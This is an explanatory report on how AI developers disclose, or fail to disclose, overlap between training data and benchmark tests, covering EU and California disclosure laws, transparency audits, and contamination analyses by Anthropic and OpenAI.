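The guide also recommends checking where a published dataset came from, because a dataset with an open license may still contain copyrighted material. The same caution applies to test questions, since someone who compiles an open set of mathematics exercises may have copied some from a benchmark without recording it.

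### What the two laws require

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

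The California law AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and military systems. The amended text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level".

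| Subject | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest | Sources or owners |
| Websites the company crawled | Names of the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners |
| Dates | Latest collection date and crawling period | Collection period and date of first use |
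| User data | Whether the company used any, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Whether the company used any |
| Processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Whether the company cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Overlap with benchmarks | Not required | Not required |

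Neither the EU law nor the California law requires a developer to compare its training data with any test. A developer could volunteer overlap figures in the EU form's optional box for other information about data processing. In California, it could mention decontamination when it explains how it cleaned the data.

The EU form's required fields are also poorly suited to finding a benchmark in the training data. A company must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the company used. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. MMLU has about 1.4 million tokens, assuming 100 per question. Even if the company had deliberately trained on the MMLU file, it could omit the name and include the file in a general description of its smaller datasets.

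The list of domains covers websites that the company crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf, but not pages it got from Common Crawl, which the form treats as a public dataset. A test question could therefore enter the training data from a website that appears nowhere in the summary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that companies couldn't tell from the instructions whether to work out the top 10% separately for text, images and other types of data or for all of them together.

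The ranges for the amount of text are very wide. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it includes both Olmo 3's pretraining text and the 3.3 billion tokens of Jiang and colleagues' small models. A leaked test would probably matter far more in the smaller amount. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for broad ranges instead of the precise figures for size and composition that the think tank had proposed.

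The Commission's priorities help explain these choices. Its notice gives most attention to copyright holders and also aims to protect trade secrets. The notice also aims to help researchers study a model's limitations. Overlap figures would directly serve that aim, but the Commission didn't include a field for them.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI puts the model's text data in the form's top range, more than 10 trillion tokens, and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but not the snapshots it used. In the field for the names of the most relevant domains, the company lists categories, such as patent repositories, legal and government resources, and "document-hosting and sharing services". It wrote "N/A" in the optional box on data processing.

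OpenAI collected some of the model's training data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before releasing the model in the EU. Only questions written after August 6 are certain to have been new to the first release. OpenAI applies its description of data types and quantities to all later releases, which may have trained on newer text.

In the summary, OpenAI ticked "No" for data from users' interactions with the model, possibly because GPT-6 Astra had no users before its release. It ticked "Yes" for data from its other products, explaining that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, depending on users' settings. Someone who had pasted private test questions into ChatGPT with training switched on would have reason to worry that the model was trained on them, though the summary doesn't show whether it was.

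OpenAI also discloses that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work, and that it used other models to generate examples for tasks and formats where training data was scarce. Someone testing the model on office work can infer that it was trained on examples of such work, but can't tell how closely those examples resembled the test.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has even less detail. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including later models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, and names no datasets or crawled domains. In the field for the largest public datasets, Google writes that they cover "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and its entry for domains is much the same. It describes its private datasets as including educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics,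 which could fit exam questions as well as ordinary textbooks.

Google lists Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as the latest date of data collection, and adds that it may update models afterwards. The model family went on the market in November 2025, ten months after the cutoff, and post-training may have added newer material, so an evaluator can't assume that a test from mid-2025 was new to the model.

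Both companies also reuse wording from one model's summary to another's. OpenAI describes its smaller public datasets in the same words for GPT-6 Astra as in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*. Google repeats its answer about domains in the summary for its Gemma 4 models. These passages therefore do little to help an evaluator tell whether a newer model scored higher because of newer data.

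Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades them using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most companies name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none had listed the specific websites they crawled. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models without one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias got an A+ on both measures. The lab pays particular attention to the needs of rights holders, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean that an evaluator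 can use the summary to find test questions in the training data.

Enforcement may lead to more complete answers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether it used specific content. Even strict enforcement would therefore not show whether a company had trained on a particular test.

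### California's disclosures and the xAI lawsuit

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. OpenAI puts the amount of data at "trillions of tokens" and says it processes the data with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Those techniques might include removing test questions, which would make benchmark scores more trustworthy, or selecting text that raises the scores, which would make them less trustworthy. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure as more structured.

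Even the dates are hard to use. In its California disclosure, OpenAI wrote that it started collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU disclosure it wrote that GPT-6 Astra's crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to when someone else archived the pages.

A lawsuit will help determine how much detail California can demand about training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company. In the order, the judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency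 Law* (2026).

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. As of November 28 it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California's lawyers replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

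That defense also shows why the law is of limited use to evaluators. The law is easier to defend the less it makes companies disclose, but a high-level description can't show which test questions a model has seen. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer could affect any later attempt to require overlap figures, which this case doesn't involve.

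### How far a list of sources can replace overlap figures

A list of training data sources is most useful when a test draws on one well-known source. If a developer lists Wikipedia, for example, its model was probably trained on the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, though not necessarily on the questions. A site's absence from the list is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on that site's test questions, because people copy test questions to other websites.

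A more precise list could put an upper limit on some kinds of exposure. Suppose a developer names the exact Common Crawl snapshots it used. These are public, so an evaluator with enough computing power could search them for a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Suppose 50 turn up. The model may not have seen all of them, because developers filter web pages heavily. In making Dolma, the first stage of cleaning alone removed 84% of the Common Crawl text by size. But exact copies from those snapshots can account for no more than 5% of the test. If the model scored 65%, the earlier formula puts its accuracy on new questions at no less than

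(0.65 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.63,

assuming that the 50 questions are no easier than the rest and that the model had no other exposure to the test.

For many purposes, a range of 63% to 65% would be good enough. An evaluator can't calculate such a range from OpenAI's summary, because it names Common Crawl but not the snapshots used, which OpenAI could list in one line. Common Crawl already had 97 snapshots by February 2024. An evaluator would have to search them all and would probably find more of the questions, which would raise the upper limit on exposure.

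Even then, the calculation would leave out reworded questions and all data that isn't public, including licensed data, the developer's own crawls, users' conversations and synthetic text. A complete list of public datasets also doesn't show what is in them. Spiesberger and colleagues had to search Olmo 3's published data to find the ZebraLogic copies.

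## Why most developers report little about overlap

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to report train-test overlap, so outsiders get overlap figures only if a developer volunteers them or publishes its training data. Two groups of researchers, with several members in common, have checked how often that happens.

### An audit of 30 models

Zhang and colleagues examined one flagship model from each of 30 developers. They started with the models on HELM's MMLU leaderboard and added others they considered important. For each developer, they picked the latest flagship with public benchmark results published before September 1, 2024. They then searched the developer's papers, technical reports and web pages for terms such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram", and read the passages they found.

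Each developer scored 1 or 0. A developer with public training data scored 1, since anyone could measure the overlap. To score 1, any other developer had to publish specific overlap figures for the public benchmarks on which it reported results and clearly describe its method. Removing test items from the training data could count as reporting zero overlap. The researchers didn't judge the quality of the methods.

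Nine developers met the standard for reporting overlap. Four of them had published their training data: EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Together AI and BigCode. The other five had published some analysis of overlap.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Overlap for 6 of the 8 public tests on which it gave results |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Overlap for 15 tests |
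| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Overlap for 8 of 14 tests |
| Writer, Palmyra X V3 | Overlap for 27 tests, with some found on 13 |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence | Which 12 of its 24 tests it had filtered out of its training data |

The other 21 developers failed. (The paper's text once gives the number as 23, but its table lists 21.) Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues found no analysis for the remaining 20.

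Only six developers would have passed without prompting. The researchers wrote to all 24 that had scored 0, and three of these then published enough to pass. Writer ran the researchers' script over its pretraining and instruction data, and Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report. Apple had already filtered its data, so it only had to name the benchmarks. Some developers will evidently report overlap if asked, but most of the 24 did not.

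### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. No company earned the point for train-test overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years.

The lower average is poor evidence that companies became more secretive about overlap, because the 2024 edition had no question about overlap. Wan and colleagues also made many questions stricter. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the Index.

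A company can report some overlap and still score zero. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which lists IBM's answers and scores, states that to earn credit, a company must describe its method and report the overlap for every capability test on which it publishes results. OpenAI passed the earlier audit with figures for six of GPT-4's eight tests, but would have failed under this rule.

Individual companies provide better evidence of a decline. OpenAI published an overlap analysis for GPT-4, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists overlap for o3, a 2025 model, as "Not disclosed." Meta reported overlap for Llama 3.1 but published no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Both companies already had a way to measure overlap, so a lack of methods can't fully explain why they stopped publishing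 figures.

Stanford had apparently not released a 2026 edition of the Index by early December, so the evidence on later models is patchy. Anthropic has become more open about its methods. The 2024 audit found no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the company's filters and reports that AIME questions got through them. This description is useful, but it doesn't show how much of each test was in the training data.

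Other developers still describe their data only in general terms. OpenAI says in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5.2's training data came from the public internet, outside partners, and its own users, trainers and researchers. Downloadable models seldom come with enough detail either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source.

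### What companies have said about their reasons

IBM told the Index team that it reported no overlap figures for its Granite 3 models because it had not measured overlap. It said it would measure it for Granite 4 and publish the results in the summer of 2025.

IBM probably reported little about overlap because it didn't consider it a priority. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since the company disclosed what Granite 3 cost and how much water its training used. It was also the only one of the 13 companies to let outsiders such as auditors see its training data, according to Stanford HAI.

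Some companies also explained why they would not take part in the Index. One said that it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. That objection is odd, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. These answers concern all 100 questions and may have little to do with overlap, but they fit a wider loss of interest. Only 30% of the companies the Index team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

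The other explanations depend largely on inference.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The developer never measured overlap | Documented for IBM's Granite 3 |
| Disclosure may invite copyright claims | Inference by Wan and colleagues about training data in general |
| Disclosure may help competitors | Documented as xAI's argument in court, about data sources |
| Developers have no agreed measure | Documented, but its effect on disclosure is an inference |
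| Developers keep poor records of training stages | Suspicion of Zhang and colleagues |
| Searching takes too much effort | Documented that it takes work, but its effect on disclosure is an inference |
| Developers gain little from disclosure | Inference by both groups of researchers |

### Copyright claims and competitors

Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data. As an example, they cite the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors. The argument is plausible, though they don't quote any company that gives this reason.

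Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to publish no overlap figures, because it is mainly a reason to hide sources. If a developer reports that 4% of GSM8K was in its training data, a publisher learns nothing about whether the developer used its books. Reporting overlap with tests built from copyrighted text is riskier. For example, the company Writer reported overlap with CNN/Daily Mail, a benchmark made from news articles, and a news company might take such a figure as a hint that the developer had trained on its work. But a developer with this worry could leave out those few tests and still report figures for mathematics and programming.

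Competition raises a similar issue. In the California lawsuit, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could help rivals, although a company trying to overturn a law has reason to emphasize the harm. Overlap figures would reveal much less than a list of sources. At most, a high figure for math competition problems might suggest that the developer had collected a lot of them.

Lawsuits and competition affect the whole industry, so they can't easily explain why companies differ so much in what they disclose. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

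That conclusion is convincing for the Index overall but not for overlap, where all 13 companies scored zero. A shared obstacle could explain the zeros, but so could the strict scoring rule, which would give no credit to a company that reported overlap for nine of its ten tests.

### The lack of an agreed measure

The choice of measure can change the result, as it did for the altered ferry question, so a careful developer may look worse than a careless one. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each test item, picked three random passages of 50 characters, and searched the training data only for those. Suppose a test question has 1,000 characters, of which a stretch of 200 also appears in the training data. A passage of 50 characters can start in 951 places, and 151 of these put it entirely inside the copied stretch. The chance that at least one of three random passages finds the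 copy is

1 − (1 − 151/951)³ ≈ 0.40.

If 100 questions each contained such a stretch, OpenAI's method would flag about 40, while a developer that checked every possible passage would flag all 100. Readers who compared only the two figures would think the second developer had two and a half times as much overlap.

The lack of a standard for measuring overlap better explains why published figures are hard to compare than why most developers publish none. Meta and Alibaba used different methods, described them, and published their figures. No developer is on record as withholding figures because there is no standard.

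### Training records and the cost of searching

A developer can measure overlap only if it knows what it trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers don't keep good records of every training stage, but they have no evidence from inside a company. Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the 13 companies they studied publicly disclosed their training stages. OpenAI did not, but a company can keep good records without publishing them.

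There is better evidence that developers can lose track of test questions in their data, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and the Olmo team did with the ZebraLogic puzzles. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for reinforcement learning, so a developer that searched only its pretraining data would miss a leak like that.

Computing costs are unlikely to stop a large company from looking for exact matches. A program can load the n-grams from many benchmarks into memory and check for all of them in one pass through the training data. At the rate reported for filtering Dolma, reading Olmo 3's pretraining text would take about 2,900 processor-hours, or $290 at ten cents per processor-hour.

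Searching by meaning is much more expensive. At the speed of Spiesberger and colleagues' search, computing embeddings for all of Olmo 3's pretraining text would take about 35,000 hours of high-end processor time. According to Stanford CRFM, IBM told the Index team that it had assumed a price of $2.25 an hour for its training processors. At that price, the embeddings would cost about $79,000, and the developer would also have to pay for a language model to judge the closest matches.

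Even so, $79,000 is less than 1% of the $10 million that IBM estimated as the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, a small one by industry standards. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle. Someone has to gather the data from every stage, check whether the matches are real, write up the results, and repeat some of this for each new benchmark. No source gives a figure for that work.

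### A shared protocol that few developers used

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make reporting easier. They designed a protocol in which they would supply the test questions and a script, and each developer would run the script on its own training data, so the data would never leave the company. The developer would send back an overlap score for every test item, and the researchers would combine the scores and publish figures for each benchmark.

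Every developer would have used the same HELM tests and measures, based on runs of 13 tokens. The script measured questions and answers separately. The researchers called overlap "likely" for an item if at least 80% of the tokens in both its question and its answer matched the training data, and "possible" if there was any match. This approach would have made developers' figures comparable and helped readers tell a leaked answer from a common phrase.

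Meta, Cohere and Writer showed interest in the protocol, but few developers adopted it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives to be transparent.

Almost all the developers the researchers worked with were willing to provide scores for individual items, but not to reveal which items these were or what text had matched. One developer shared the matching text, which saved its staff time because the researchers could calculate new measures themselves. Another ran an early version of the script that recorded only whether each item had a match, and the researchers never got a full run.

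If a developer published overlap scores without identifying the test questions, readers could still see how common overlap was, but nobody outside the company could remove the exposed questions and recalculate the model's score.

The weak response supports the view that incentives matter, because the protocol offered a common method and kept the data private. But it doesn't rule out other reasons, since developers still had to spend time on the work and some may have feared the results. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the developers that declined told them, so their explanation is a judgment from experience.

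### What a developer gains or loses by reporting

Companies publish benchmark results partly to show that their products are better than their rivals'. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies had published such results, but only two had provided the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

Overlap figures can make a good result less impressive. Suppose two models each score 70%, and one developer reports that 10% of the test was in its training data. By the earlier formula, that model's accuracy on new questions could be as low as

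(0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.67.

A developer that honestly reports overlap can lose out to one that publishes only a score. The second developer's model may have been trained on more of the test, but a reader who takes both scores at face value will prefer it.

Readers could get developers to report overlap by assuming that any developer who doesn't report it has a lot. The developer with the least overlap would then benefit from publishing its figure. That would give the developer with the next least a reason to publish too, and so on until only the one with the most stayed silent. Economists call this *unraveling*. It works only if readers believe the figures and can compare them. At present, outsiders usually can't check how a developer searched for overlap, and a low figure may only mean that the search was weak.

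Disclosure can therefore help a developer if its overlap is low and readers trust the figure. Neither group of researchers measured how customers react to overlap figures, so it is unknown whether the benefit would be large enough to matter.

Not reporting overlap can also hurt a developer. Zhang and colleagues describe accusations that OpenAI had cheated with o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI denied them, and outsiders had no good way to settle the matter. A published overlap analysis might have helped OpenAI, though people who already distrusted the company might not have believed its figures either.

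Customers could provide a stronger incentive. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know more before buying. But none of the four earned the point for overlap. Either their customers haven't asked for these figures, or the companies haven't felt enough pressure to publish them.

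The largest developers may have even less reason to change. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the Index. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, a single point for reporting overlap is unlikely to persuade them to do it.

### Academic researchers

Lack of access to training data is the best-documented explanation for missing overlap figures. Many papers that report scores for closed models come from academics, who have no product to protect but can't report overlap because the companies don't give them access to the data.

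Academics can look for signs of exposure in a model's answers, but the available methods often miss it. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could fine-tune its model to avoid revealing training data, which would make those methods even less reliable. An academic who finds no sign of exposure can report the check but can't guarantee that the test was new to the model.

Better reporting by developers would only partly solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to report overlap for the public tests on which they publish results. If an academic writes a new benchmark and tries it on five closed models, every developer could follow the proposal in full and the academic would still have no overlap figures for the new benchmark. To get them, the academic would have to persuade five companies to search their data.

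Academics who test an open-data model such as Olmo 3 can search its training data for overlap without anyone's permission. They can't blame a company's secrecy if they don't report overlap, although a small research group may struggle to search terabytes of text by meaning.

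## Ways to report exposure alongside a benchmark score

After searching its training data for test questions, a developer can publish the share that matched, recalculate the score without those questions, test the model on rewritten questions, or stop using the benchmark. Developers have tried all of these, and some have drawn stronger conclusions than their evidence supports.

### What developers should publish

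Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that developers who report a score on a public test also publish overlap figures or their training data, though developers would choose the tests and how to measure overlap. Zhang and colleagues compare this to statistics, where researchers publish confidence intervals because their field expects it, without a third party setting the criteria.

Comparing overlap figures to confidence intervals explains their purpose well, but overlap figures are much harder to check. If a model gets 390 of 500 questions right, anyone can calculate that its score is 78.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.4% to 81.6%. Only someone with the training data can calculate overlap, and the result depends on the matching rule. A longer test also narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the inflation caused by exposure. If 12% of the questions leaked, the score is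 about as inflated on a test of 5,000 questions as on one of 500.

In their audit, Zhang and colleagues counted developers as reporting zero overlap if they had filtered test questions out of their data. This is generous because filters can fail, and OpenAI and Anthropic discovered failures in theirs only by checking the data again afterwards. A report should therefore include the results of a search done after filtering.

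### What outsiders can report

People without access to a model's training data can still pool what they know. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database that the CONDA workshop on data contamination set up for this purpose. Each entry names a corpus or model and a benchmark, and gives the percentage of the benchmark's training, development and test questions that the contributor found contaminated. Contributors state whether they searched the data or inferred the overlap from a model's behaviour, and must supply evidence or cite a paper that does. Other people can discuss an entry before the organizers accept it.

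By June 2024, 23 contributors had submitted 566 entries covering 91 datasets. The report lists 432 cases of contamination, 317 of them in test sets, and 144 cases where contributors found none. (Those add up to 576, not 566, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) The report counts any overlap above 0% as contamination.

Researchers can use the database to avoid benchmarks that are known to have leaked, but it is a poor guide to which models had the most exposure. It lists 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3, the most of any model, and one for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had published its own overlap analysis of GPT-3, which gave contributors many results to submit. A developer that publishes no such analysis will usually have few entries. Sainz and colleagues call the evidence "hardly comparable" and advise users to check how contributors collected it.

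Benchmark writers can also look for exposure before they release a test. The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes running contamination tests, holding back some questions, and checking whether common training corpora contain the benchmark's source material or similar data. Searching for similar data is especially useful because it covers more than copied questions.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, answer this checklist for their tests of rule-following in invented languages. They give a model the rules of each language but no example output, and they chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text. They report a corpus search, admit that they withheld no questions, and mention that ChatGPT seemed to recall their project.

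These answers are candid, but they leave the exposure of some models unknown. A search of a public corpus can't show what was in the private training data of GPT-4o, one of the models tested. ChatGPT's apparent recall might come from training data, or from notes the product may have stored from a user's earlier conversations.

Newly written questions don't fully solve the problem for benchmark writers either. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark built from public bug reports and code changes, can collect tasks created after any chosen date. But many model developers don't disclose when their training data ends, so it's often unclear which date to choose. *Longtail-SWE* therefore acknowledges that it can't rule out overlap with training data.

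### Scores without the matching questions

In an early example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the company reported the model's scores on whole benchmarks alongside its scores on the "clean" questions, for which a search had found no overlap with the training data. It also disclosed that a filtering bug had left some overlapping text in the training data. The comparison is biased if the overlapping questions are easier or harder than the rest, but readers could see both scores.

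*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows why an overlap percentage isn't enough without the recalculated scores. In its logic test, 175 of 450 questions (38.9%) shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. The researchers had drawn the test and part of the training data from the same pool of puzzles. Their script checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this pool because they had assumed it was only for testing.

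Removing the 175 questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. The researchers interpret this variation as a sign that the versions had memorized different amounts. That is plausible, but the versions may also have differed in how well they handled the remaining questions. In either case, a reader who knew only the 38.9% figure could not have corrected any of the scores.

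### Three decisions about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses contamination in unusual detail. The company recalculated the scores for one family of benchmarks, rewrote part of another benchmark, and left out a third.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The original programmers' fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. Anthropic found some signs of memorization on all three versions it examined. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original and reproduced its exact helper functions.

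Anthropic had a Claude-based auditor compare every attempted fix with the original fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorized it. The auditor was told to look for signs such as copied comments and to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If the probability for any model's attempt was above a cut-off, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models. It then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off.

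Filtering at the reference cut-off of 0.7 removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest possible lead at the 0.7 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

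This is good evidence that copied fixes don't account for most of the lead. It doesn't show that they account for none of it. Suppose the lead on SWE-bench Verified shrank by the full 3.5 points when the filter removed 10% of the problems. The lead on the removed problems would then have been

(13.1 − 0.9 × 9.6) / 0.1 ≈ 45 points,

compared with 9.6 points on the rest. Harder problems could produce a difference like this, since a better model may pull further ahead on them, but so could memorization. Anthropic notes that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems that the older models couldn't solve. That fits its statement that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement. Its later conclusion, that memorization "does not explain" the improvement, is too strong.

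Trying every cut-off protects against a badly chosen one, but not against mistakes in the auditor's estimates. If a model reproduces a memorized fix in different words, the auditor may give the problem a low probability of exposure, and it will stay in the test at almost any cut-off.

Using Claude to audit Claude adds a risk because the auditor may have trained on the same repositories as the models it is judging. It has to decide what any competent programmer would write, and it could mistake a fix from its training data for the obvious solution and fail to flag the similarity. Anthropic gives no error rates for the auditor. Experienced programmers, or another company's model, could judge a sample of the same fixes to show whether the auditor makes this mistake.

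The method can also make the filtered score too low. A fix that works is more likely to resemble the original than one that fails, so the filter will tend to remove problems that a model solved without having memorized the answer.

CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic searched its pretraining data and found most of the question-and-answer pairs there, even though it had filtered out the test images. To test whether this exposure affected scores, staff altered 100 questions or their charts so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

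A model that relied mainly on memorized answers should have done much worse on the rewritten questions, so the test rules out a large effect. It is weaker evidence against a small one. All three models improved, which suggests the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier. If they were 4 points easier and memorization had added 3 points to the original score, the model would still score 1 point higher on the rewritten set. With 100 questions and a score near 86%, the 95% confidence interval is also about ±7 points.

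Comparing the model with other companies' models doesn't settle whether exposure affected the score, because those models may have trained on the same public papers. Many of the rewritten questions also seem to use the original charts, so they can test whether the model memorized an answer but not whether training on the paper helped it interpret the chart.

Anthropic found that its training data contained a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark based on material such as university exams and textbooks. Only the few questions about charts were easy to rewrite, and those wouldn't represent the whole benchmark, so Anthropic published no score.

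This decision is cautious and complies with Zhang and colleagues' rule, which applies only to scores that a developer publishes. But readers get no score and no overlap figure more precise than "a large fraction". A less scrupulous developer could use contamination as an excuse to hide a disappointing result. Publishing the score with the percentage of matched images would have avoided both problems, though some readers would have quoted the score and ignored the warning.

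Another approach is to estimate how much of a score could come from memorization, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online. Some answers had leaked onto the web and had probably entered the training data. Without search tools or extended reasoning, the model got 24.0% right. Some of its longer responses showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among responses of up to 5,000 tokens a better upper limit on memorization.

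The model's ordinary BrowseComp score was 86.9%. If it had seen 15.1% of the answers and got all of those questions right, its accuracy on the rest would be

(0.869 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 0.846.

Using 24.0% instead of 15.1% gives about 83%. Neither figure is a strict limit, because a model may recall an answer only after reasoning for a while, but the estimate is still useful and takes little work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on the same benchmark, but Anthropic gives no matching estimate for it, so readers can't tell how much of the 3.2-point lead might come from exposure.

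### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it selected in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and exposure as the two reasons.

Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests required a detail that was missing from the problem. One test would reject a working fix unless it used the function name "get_annotation".

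To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone in one case. GPT-5 had the original fixes and could have given hints, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such hints.

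The results are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many, so it can't show how much exposure raised the scores. Its claim that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure is therefore plausible but unproven. The faulty tests alone would have justified the withdrawal.

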